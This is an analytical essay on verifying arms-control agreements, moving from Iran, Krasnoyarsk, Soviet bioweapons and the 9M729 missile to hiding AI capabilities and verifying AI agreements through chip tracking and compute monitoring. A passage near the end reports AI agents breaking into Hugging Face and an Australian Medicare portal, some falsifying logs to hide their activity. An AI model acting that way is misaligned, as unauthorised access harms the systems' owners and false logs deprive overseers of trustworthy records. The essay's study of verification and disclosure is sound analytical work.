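Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Bombs usually need about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, only about 7 are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. If no uranium-235 is lost, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60%, and only about 4 more to reach 90%.

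The agency's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The stockpile contained up to

0.60 × 440.9 ≈ 265 kilograms

which is enough for about ten weapons. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not seen it since the bombing. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. It cannot say how much of the rest survived.

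In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to make sure that nobody misused what inspectors learned. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* bases this account on a confidential IAEA report that the Associated Press had seen. The press's access to that report gave some support to Iran's concern about confidentiality.

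Iran fears that inspection data would help the United States and Israel choose targets. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account, says Tehran believes that Washington can see what the inspectors report. This is an extreme form of the trade-off between transparency and security, because the information inspectors most need, the location of the surviving uranium, is also what an attacker would most want.

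The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) dismisses Iran's argument for suspending inspections as a pretext and calls transparency the best protection against attack. The claim about transparency is hard to accept, because inspectors were still working in Iran when Israel bombed its declared enrichment plants in 2025. But the editorial is right that the treaty does not let a member suspend inspections until the agency takes a political position. Iran would also have reason to refuse inspections if it wanted to keep the uranium for a bomb.

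Any solution would have to let inspectors check the uranium without revealing where Iran keeps it. For example, Iran could bring containers to an agreed place for inspectors to measure, while the United States and Israel both promise not to attack. But satellites could follow the containers back, and Iran has little reason to trust such a promise after the June memorandum failed. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back.

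Neither side had changed its position by early December 2026. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Two days later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said giving up the enriched uranium was a "red line". On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

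## What happens when the two sides are rival great powers?

Iran faced sanctions, a referral to the Security Council and eventually bombing. None of these was a realistic answer to cheating by the Soviet Union or Russia, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons and veto any Security Council resolution. An accuser facing such a rival has to rely mainly on what the rival wants from it, such as a treaty that restrains both sides, further treaties or better relations.

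The earlier formula for threats still applies if the punishment is the loss of an agreement. Let T be what the agreement, and any that might follow it, are worth to the violator, and V what the violation is worth. Let w be the chance that the accuser walks away if the violation continues, and l the chance that it walks away even if the violator puts things right. The violator gives way when

(w − l)T > V

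Suppose V is 30 and the gap between w and l is 50 percentage points. If T is 100, the threat is worth 50, which is more than V, so the violator gives way. If T is 40, the threat is worth only 20 and fails. A violator that would be glad to see the treaty end has a T of zero or less, so threatening to leave cannot make it give way.

A great power can also answer an accusation with one of its own, because its rival has similar weapons and secrets. Moscow did this when it was accused over a radar, biological weapons and a cruise missile.

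### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Each country could build early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. Such radars took five to seven years to build, so the negotiators expected satellites to reveal a forbidden defence long before it was ready.

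In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it would track objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. But the radar pointed towards the horizon, and a radar built to track satellites would point upwards. Even critics of President Reagan's arms-control policy found the explanation unconvincing.

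American agencies agreed that the radar broke the treaty but disagreed about its purpose. Pentagon officials thought the Soviets had chosen the site to help direct a missile defence. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar was mainly meant to fill a gap in early warning. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, a collection of Kremlin documents with commentary, says the CIA also correctly identified lower costs and better transport as the reasons for the location. The government did not declassify the CIA's assessment until 2000.

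Koch and colleagues trace six years of bargaining in which the Soviet position kept changing and the American one did not:

| Date | Soviet position | American response |
|---|---|---|
| From 1983 | The radar is for tracking objects in space, and nobody can judge it until it operates. | It violates the treaty, and the Soviet Union must dismantle it. |
| October 1985 | Both sides should stop building, with the United States halting work on radars in Greenland and Britain. | The American radars are legal replacements for older ones. |
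| October 1987 | Construction will stop for a year. | Only dismantling will do. |
| 1988 | The equipment will go if both sides promise not to leave the ABM Treaty. | There can be no such promise until the Soviet Union corrects its violations. |
| September 1988 | The site could become an international space centre. | Only dismantling will do. |
| September 1989 | The Soviet Union will dismantle the radar without conditions. | The United States accepts. |

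In September 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who was campaigning against military secrecy, brought three members of the US Congress to the site. Their party took more than 1,000 photographs. The legislators judged the radar poorly suited to directing a missile defence or tracking satellites. They thought it was meant for early warning but was too unfinished to count as a violation yet. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a State Department spokesman welcomed the visit but said such tours were "no substitute for effective verification".

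The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* raised the possibility that the tour was a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so. Soviet documents show that some officials recognised the mistake. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, admitted in an internal memo that the radar violated the treaty. In November 1987 five senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, advised seeking American concessions in return for action on the radar. The *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) still insisted that the station was for tracking space objects, even as it offered to remove the equipment.

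Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament on 23 October 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he implied the military had misled the country's leaders, who had needed time to learn "the whole truth". His account was doubtful, since he had signed the advice of November 1987. A senior American official nevertheless called the speech encouraging. Washington had little reason to argue about who had known what, because satellites could show whether the radar was coming down. By February 1993 the main building had shrunk from 19 storeys to five.

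### Pressure, patience or Gorbachev's politics?

Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness and rank Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader in 1985 second. Yet they describe little pressure. The United States designed no penalty specifically for the radar, and Koch and colleagues found no evidence that it considered economic sanctions. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits in SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range weapons, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general.

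Washington also enforced its main diplomatic threat loosely. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones. Nine months later he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while the radar was still standing.

The United States made the threat more specific in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), which ruled out START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar existed. The statement also raised the possibility of declaring a material breach, which could have given the United States grounds to end the ABM Treaty, but Washington never declared one. After Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar, President George H. W. Bush was willing to sign START if the work was making reasonable progress.

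The American demand was the same in 1983 as in 1989, so it cannot by itself explain why the Soviet Union gave way when it did. Gorbachev's wish for better relations and lower military spending explains the timing better. But he defended the radar for more than four years, and he would probably have kept at least the buildings if Washington had accepted one of his compromises. American firmness therefore best explains why the Soviet Union gave up the whole radar.

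Soviet leaders also wanted to preserve the treaty they were violating. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling the radar would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to START and strengthen Soviet complaints about the American radars. *The Christian Science Monitor*'s "And in Moscow" pointed to another motive, removing an argument for Reagan's planned missile defences. In the formula, T was large, and V was small because the radar was only half built.

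Waiting also carried little risk for the United States, because the radar never operated and it could watch by satellite for any sign that the radar was about to. It could repeat its demand for six years without falling behind militarily. Waiting that long would have been much riskier with a weapon it could not see.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides no routine inspections. American suspicions grew after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where the Soviet military had a biological weapons facility. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on tainted meat.

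In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He revealed that his employer, a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat, was developing biological weapons. *Biohazard*, by the agency's former first deputy chief, Alibek, describes a secret network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

The American and British ambassadors raised the matter privately in Moscow in May 1990. Their governments were negotiating with Gorbachev over German unification and nuclear weapons, and they feared that a public scandal would weaken him. Biopreparat and the Soviet commission for military industry wrote a reply denying everything. When Alibek delivered it to Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, Karpov said he knew none of it was true. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes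 Kremlin documents showing that top Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while rejecting the protests.

The private approach did lead to visits in January 1991, when American and British experts went to four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts said the work was defensive, but the visitors saw large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne germs. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a technician told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox virus. The technician's superiors then denied it. The visits made the experts more suspicious.

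Soviet experts visited American sites that December. One of them, Alibek, left for the United States the following year and later wrote that he had found no sign of an offensive programme at the sites, but that his superiors wanted the report to say there was one. A visit could persuade an individual expert without changing his government's position.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral agreement

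Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, went further than Gorbachev. In January 1992 he acknowledged that the country had fallen behind in carrying out the convention. In April he banned offensive work, and in May he said the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. But Russia's official declaration that year said little about producing and stockpiling weapons, and the United States called it incomplete and misleading in places. Yeltsin could blame the Soviet government for the past, but he still depended on officers who had run the programme and wanted to protect what remained of it.

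In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that set out a way to check his promises:

1. American and British experts could visit any non-military biological site in Russia. An online history, *Soviet biological weapons program*, quotes terms that included access to "the entire facility", samples and interviews.
2. Russian experts could then make comparable visits to American and British sites.
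3. Working groups would negotiate rules for visiting military sites in all three countries.

The agreement therefore gave access first to the sites the Western governments already knew most about. It postponed access to the military sites, where those governments had the strongest reasons to suspect that work was continuing. Teams visited several non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments never agreed on visits to the military ones. The talks gradually ended over the next two years, and no Western team entered the main military laboratories at Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk).

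Reciprocity was one of the obstacles. Yeltsin could hardly have defended the visits at home without it, but it let Russian officials treat both sides as equally suspect. Russian experts visited plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, including one in Indiana that the US Army had built for biological weapons during the Second World War. Every demand for wider access in Russia could now prompt a similar one for access to Western companies and military laboratories, which also had secrets.

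Western governments also had other priorities in Russia, such as securing its nuclear weapons and supporting Yeltsin. They never made visits to military sites a condition of something he badly needed, as Washington had done with START and the radar. Such a condition might still have failed, because Yeltsin's control over the army was uncertain and satellite photographs could not confirm that a laboratory had stopped its work. But without that pressure, the Russian military had little reason to open its sites. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

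The private approach of 1990 gave Western experts access they had never had before, which a public accusation might have prevented. Its weakness was that the governments kept handling the matter discreetly after the visits had stopped producing answers.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, although the ban had no end date. In 2013 American officials began to complain privately to Russia about a new cruise missile, and in July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing it in violation of the treaty.

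Russia denied the charge. According to a State Department report quoted in *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017), the Americans privately gave the Russians the names of the companies that built the missile, the Russian designation of the launcher vehicle and the coordinates of the tests. The treaty's compliance commission met in 2016 for the first time in 13 years, and the Americans presented their evidence again. To protect their sources, they did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017.

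This secrecy was understandable, but it left outsiders with an accusation they could not check and a flat denial. Russia also countercharged that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, since the ship-based version could. The United States answered that the land-based launchers lacked the necessary software, among other things. Ryan considers the American launchers so close to a violation that the difference may be negligible, but he also notes that Russia appeared to have tested and deployed its missile.

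After the United States named the 9M729, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but insisted that it was legal. In January 2019 the Russian military showed the missile's launch canister to journalists and foreign officers, and gave its range as 480 kilometres. This claim was hard to disprove on the spot, because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its canister.

The American case rested on flight tests. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles that would later go on ships or aircraft. Russia then flew the same missile from a mobile ground launcher, but kept those flights under 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. In 2025 Ukrainian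 officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but the claim fits the American account.

In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, partly because it did not bind China. In December the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Given Trump's announcement, Russia had reason to think that the United States might withdraw even if Russia destroyed the missiles, which made the gap between w and l small. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

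T was small as well. Ryan quotes Vladimir Putin saying in 2017 that the treaty had amounted to "unilateral disarmament" by the Soviet Union, because the United States kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Russia had complained about the treaty for a decade without leaving it. Moscow could keep its missile and let Washington take much of the blame for ending the agreement.

### Proportionate countermeasures or a firmer response?

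American analysts had disagreed about how to respond when the accusation became public. In *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Acton (2014) argued that the United States should stay in the treaty and make the Russian missile less useful. The United States was developing JLENS, a system of tethered airships whose radars could detect cruise missiles. Acton proposed announcing that it would test JLENS on an eastern European ally's territory unless Russia took corrective action within about six months. If Russia deployed the missile, the United States could keep the airships there and add more interceptors.

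He argued that ending the treaty would benefit Russia, which wanted the banned weapons, more than the United States, which already had cruise missiles on ships and aircraft and did not need new ones on land. He also opposed retaliating against New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, because Americans learned much more about Russian forces from its inspections than they could from Russian newspapers.

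Thomas Moore, a former Republican staff member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued for a firmer response in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*. He recalled that Reagan deployed new missiles in Europe while negotiating to ban them, and obtained a treaty under which the Soviet Union removed four warheads for every American one. Moore thought the Obama administration was wrong to seek further nuclear cuts without better verification. He added that even a few missiles matter under a treaty that allows none.

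Acton and Moore agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both thought that leaving the treaty at that point would benefit only Russia, and both wanted to deny Russia any advantage from cheating. They differed on how much new military pressure this required. In terms of the formula, Acton wanted to reduce V by making the missile less effective, while Moore hoped that American strength would raise T by giving Moscow a reason to want arms control again.

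Iklé would have recognised Acton's proposal as restoration, which leaves a cheater no worse off than before it cheated. It was still a sensible first step, because leaving the treaty, a stronger penalty, would have hurt the United States too. Moore was right that pressure had helped to produce the original treaty. But Reagan had offered to give up weapons that frightened Moscow, and in 2014 the United States had no comparable land-based missiles to trade.

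The United States never tested Acton's idea. One of the airships broke loose in Maryland in 2015, and the programme soon lost its funding. The later failure to save the treaty is therefore not evidence against proportionate countermeasures. However, Russia disliked the treaty, so it is doubtful that airships alone would have changed its position.

Moore warned against treating Krasnoyarsk as proof that Russia would return to compliance with the INF Treaty. He argued that the Soviet Union had probably wanted the ABM Treaty more than the United States did, but that it was unclear whether Russia wanted the INF Treaty at all. Russia did not return to compliance.

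### Four violations and twelve questions

Koch and colleagues hoped to draw lessons for the dispute over Russia's missile from four cases: Germany between the wars, the radar, Iraq and North Korea. They asked the same twelve questions about each. Some were about the violator, including its type of government, what it hoped to gain and whether it had accepted the agreement freely. Others were about how easy the violation was to hide, how clear it was when discovered, who responded and how, and whether adding inducements to penalties helped. The last two were about which side cared more about the outcome, and why deterrence and enforcement succeeded or failed.

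Their main conclusions are:

- authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat than democratic ones;
- governments are more likely to break agreements that others forced on them;
- the balance of stakes and resolve may matter most, and the violator usually cares more;
- where compliance is hard to obtain, the threat of military action may be the most effective inducement;
- bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce than multilateral ones.

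The point about stakes fits all three disputes with Moscow. The other points are less secure. The study includes only violations, so it cannot be used to compare how often democracies and dictatorships cheat, and one of its violators, Weimar Germany, was a democracy. The lesson about military threats is of little use against a nuclear-armed rival, and nobody threatened an attack over Krasnoyarsk, the study's only peaceful success.

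The claim about bilateral agreements rests mainly on that one success, and the INF Treaty was bilateral too. The trilateral process on biological weapons involved a third government, but Britain and the United States worked closely together and still failed. The radar may have been easier to deal with because it was large, unfinished and visible from space.

The study also reflects the hawkish outlook of its publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control. It questions whether the ABM Treaty brought the United States significant security benefits, and it argues for replacing Reagan's motto "trust but verify" with "verify but still don't trust." This outlook may explain why it gives American firmness more credit than Gorbachev, although its own account records no tailored penalty and shows that a linkage was abandoned.

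Some of its advice does not depend on that outlook. Koch and colleagues recommend working out which violations are likely, and how to answer each one, before signing an agreement. They also recommend setting up a team to look for ways to cheat, early enough to influence the decision whether to negotiate. The Reagan administration created a similar team in 1982, but its talks with Moscow were already under way. Koch and colleagues also warn against weakening verification because relations have improved. The INF negotiators thought 13 years of inspections would be enough for a permanent ban, so the United States no longer had a right to inspect when Russia began testing its missile.

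## What could be hidden in talks on AI capabilities, and how would it come out?

The radar at Krasnoyarsk was too large to hide, and satellites could show whether it was coming down. A finished AI model is easier to hide because it is a file of numbers, called weights, which its holder can copy onto ordinary storage drives. Nobody can simply read a model's abilities off its weights, so even the holder has to test it to find out what it can do. Developers train leading models in data centres, on thousands of specialised chips running for months. This equipment is much harder to hide than the model, and proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly start with the chips.

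### Four things a party may not disclose

An undisclosed AI capability is an AI system, or something an AI system can do, that its holder has not revealed to the party it is negotiating with. The holder may be a government or a company. It could leave four different things out of a declaration:

- **The existence of a model, a training run or a data centre.** A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Hiding one is the closest parallel to a secret enrichment plant such as Natanz.
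- **A capability it has measured.** The other side knows about the model, but the holder keeps back a test result, such as one showing that the model can find serious flaws in widely used software.
- **A capability it has not measured.** The model can do something that nobody has tested for, so the holder does not know about it either.
- **An incident.** A system has done something harmful or unauthorised, such as breaking into a computer network. An incident is not itself a capability, but it often reveals one.

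A holder can also reveal that a measured capability exists without saying what it is. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, but did not specify the discoveries, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

Capabilities that a developer has not measured have no close parallel in the weapons cases, because governments generally know whether they have built a bomb, although Saddam Hussein sometimes doubted his own officials. A developer could sign an honest declaration and learn months later that it was wrong. This would not count as concealment, which is deliberate, but the other side might be unable to tell the difference.

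In the earlier illustration, an undeclared site raised the suspicion of systematic concealment from 30% to 77%, since an honest government had only a 5% chance of such a find. Suppose instead that outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering an undeclared ability in an honest developer's model, and keep the other invented numbers the same. Then:

P(conceals systematically | ability found) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.33 ≈ 36%

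The discovery barely changes the picture. An accuser who treated it as proof of systematic concealment would be wrong nearly two times in three.

If a party has to declare only the capabilities it has measured, it has a reason not to measure them. An agreement could remove that reason by naming tests that every party must run, so that skipping one would be a breach. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule requiring developers to test future models for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction.

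### The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and no second round followed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

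On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments then announced two things:

- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November;
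- a communication channel for AI incidents.

The Chinese announcement (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026) closely matches the American one, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither government explained which incidents would count or what it would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Reuters reported that the channel was still not operating in mid-November and that senior officials were contacting each other directly (cited in VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

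Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. The same report raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

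Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's published commitments are to exchange views and set up the incident channel. Even a full exchange of testing methods would not reveal the second kind of secret, since a government can explain how it tests a model without disclosing the results.

None of these agreements requires either government to declare what models it or its companies have, or what those models can do, so hiding a model would break no promise made in the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The incident channel comes closest to a duty to disclose, but its scope is still undefined.

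Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees an advantage in starting there. He argues that an alert system does not require strategic trust, because it is based on vulnerabilities that both countries share. But earlier direct lines between the two governments have not always worked. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

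Relations were worse by early December. The United States had tightened curbs on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and Beijing called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi were still due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI regulation was among the topics, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' report that relies on the South China Morning Post.

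### The accusation of copying

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before Bessent and He met, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

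Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. The agencies accept it as a legitimate technique but object to its use on an industrial scale, in disguise and against the American companies' terms of use. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

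This case resembles the older disputes because the accuser inferred a hidden activity from the traces it left. It did not breach an arms-control agreement, since China had declared nothing and the terms of use bound only the companies. The signs of copying that the agencies describe include accounts that run around the clock without a human user's pauses, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The American companies own the records of this use and have a commercial interest in the charge, which outsiders cannot easily check.

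The evidence of copying also shows little about the Chinese government's role, because companies have their own reasons to copy a stronger competitor. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

One part of the dispute does concern a public claim about a model, DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies objected that this figure left out the true cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research, so both statements could be true. Parties to an AI agreement could have the same argument over an honest declaration if they had not agreed in advance what it should include.

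Copying would also make capabilities harder to estimate. The agencies say it makes development faster and cheaper. If they are right, a government that judged a rival's models by the rival's spending or stock of chips could underestimate them.

Along with their public accusation, the agencies suggested that American companies could switch suspected copiers to less capable models without telling them. The accusation did not prevent the September agreement, but nobody had made an admission a condition of the talks.

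### Incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. An agent is a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 technical report.

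So the victim reported the incident before the responsible company knew it was involved. The false logs add a difficulty that inspectors in Iraq did not have, because an AI agent's records may be false even if no person decided to falsify them.

An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to SBS News and The Straits Times, OpenAI learned of the breach in August, reported it at least ten days later, on 10 September, and answered for it at a hearing on 6 October. These dates cannot show whether OpenAI spent the time investigating or hoped to keep the matter quiet. The tests Goldschmidt applied to undeclared nuclear work would help here too, especially whether the omission was deliberate and how fully the company cooperated afterwards.

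A government cannot warn another about an AI incident that its own companies have not reported. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would both first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, either government could be accused of hiding an incident it did not know about.

The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notification. Triolo expects that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger one. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the Australian one would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would bring more disclosures but also require each side to reveal more about what its systems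 can do.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that is spying on another won't want to report it. On 4 December the New York Times reported that American officials suspected that hackers tied to China had used an AI tool called Artex to break into government networks, including some used by the CIA and the FBI. The Chinese embassy denied the claims. Trump responded, "We spy on China, they spy on us", according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*.

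A Chinese engineer had publicly released Artex that summer to help organisations defend themselves, so the dispute was over who had used it. Wickham writes in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* that the day after the report appeared, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China. A hotline would let China deny such an attack faster, but the denial would be no easier to check.

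### Proposals for verification

An agreement with binding declarations would need some way to check them. Under a proposal by Baker and colleagues, verifiers would confirm that declared computing was used as its owner claimed and rule out large undeclared uses. The proposal covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider three goals: locating the chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and making sure that test results are authentic. Between them, the two papers discuss these main methods:

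| Method | How it would work | Main stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Verifiers follow chips from the factory, or the chips report their own location. | It needs a secure supply chain, and chips that report their location need better protection against tampering. |
| Inspections | Inspectors visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. | Governments have to grant physical access. |
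| Monitoring of computing | Features in the chips, or devices attached to them, record enough to check the declared use. | Much of the technology is unbuilt or untested against a determined state. |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or answer inspectors' questions. | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are. |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own human, cyber and signals intelligence. | It is more adversarial, and third parties cannot easily check the findings. |
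| Secure testing | Both sides approve the test, which runs in a protected computing environment. | Testing methods are still immature, even if the right model is tested. |

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a hidden data centre may be difficult to detect, whereas few companies make advanced chips, so verifiers can watch the supply chain. The method resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material, except that knowing what chips a state holds does not reveal what it has done with them.

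A data centre could keep a register of its work to show that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden training run. If a centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, it uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If verifiers can confirm 95% of the work, about 1.1 million chip-hours remain unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden run that needs 5 million. But if better algorithms cut the requirement to 1 million, the run would fit, even though the inspections were as thorough as before. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties of verification. Training spread across many sites is another, because verifiers might then have to watch quite small data centres too.

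Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The weapons cases give both views some support. Vladimir Pasechnik and Chang Hsien-yi exposed programmes that other methods had not fully revealed, but the Soviet programme had run for years before Pasechnik defected.

Baker and colleagues hope to make up for the weakness of any one method by combining six largely independent layers of verification. Three of these (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) need relatively little new technology. If each had a 40% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

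1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

These numbers are invented, and the result assumes that the detection methods fail independently. If a violation involves only a small and loyal group, whistleblowing and interviews are likely to fail together, and the real figure could be much closer to 40%.

Many of the technical methods are meant to ease the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors could visit data centres now, but a government may fear that they will learn about its models or help a rival steal them. Companies have similar fears. Anthropic said in December that it limits what it publishes about its security controls because attackers could use the information. A device that confirmed how chips were used and revealed nothing else would come close to the ideal monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's model. Nobody has shown that such a device would withstand tampering by a powerful state. Scher and Thiergart estimate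 that most of the approaches they describe need years of research before anyone could use them.

The methods work better for some of the four kinds of secret than for others. Tracking chips and monitoring their use could reveal an undeclared data centre or training run. They would reveal much less about a test result that a developer had withheld, which is more likely to come out through staff, documents or a new test. Only testing, or use by someone else, can reveal a capability that the holder has not measured. Both papers mainly cover how parties develop and deploy models, so an incident may come out first through its victim, as it did at Hugging Face.

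### What the proposals leave open after detection

Scher and Thiergart exclude enforcement from their scope, so they do not address Iklé's question of what should follow detection. Baker and colleagues go somewhat further, with an appendix on acting on ambiguous findings. They suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that verifiers could presume a party that refuses is hiding something more serious, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

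A rule that makes refusing inspection a breach is safer than one that presumes the refusing party is hiding something, because verifiers can usually see whether a party has let them in. Foreign governments' misreading of Iraq's obstruction showed the risk of presuming concealment. A government that shut inspectors out of a data centre might be hiding a forbidden model, or it might be protecting military secrets stored in the same building.

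Baker and colleagues also urge caution about verification tools that could be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If monitoring equipment could also shut down a country's chips, Pauly's assurance dilemma would apply, because the country would have to trust its rival not to shut them down after it had complied. Joint approval would make that trust easier, but it would also let a violator's friends block a response, as Russia and China did for Syria in the Security Council.

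## Which of these responses would work for hidden AI capabilities?

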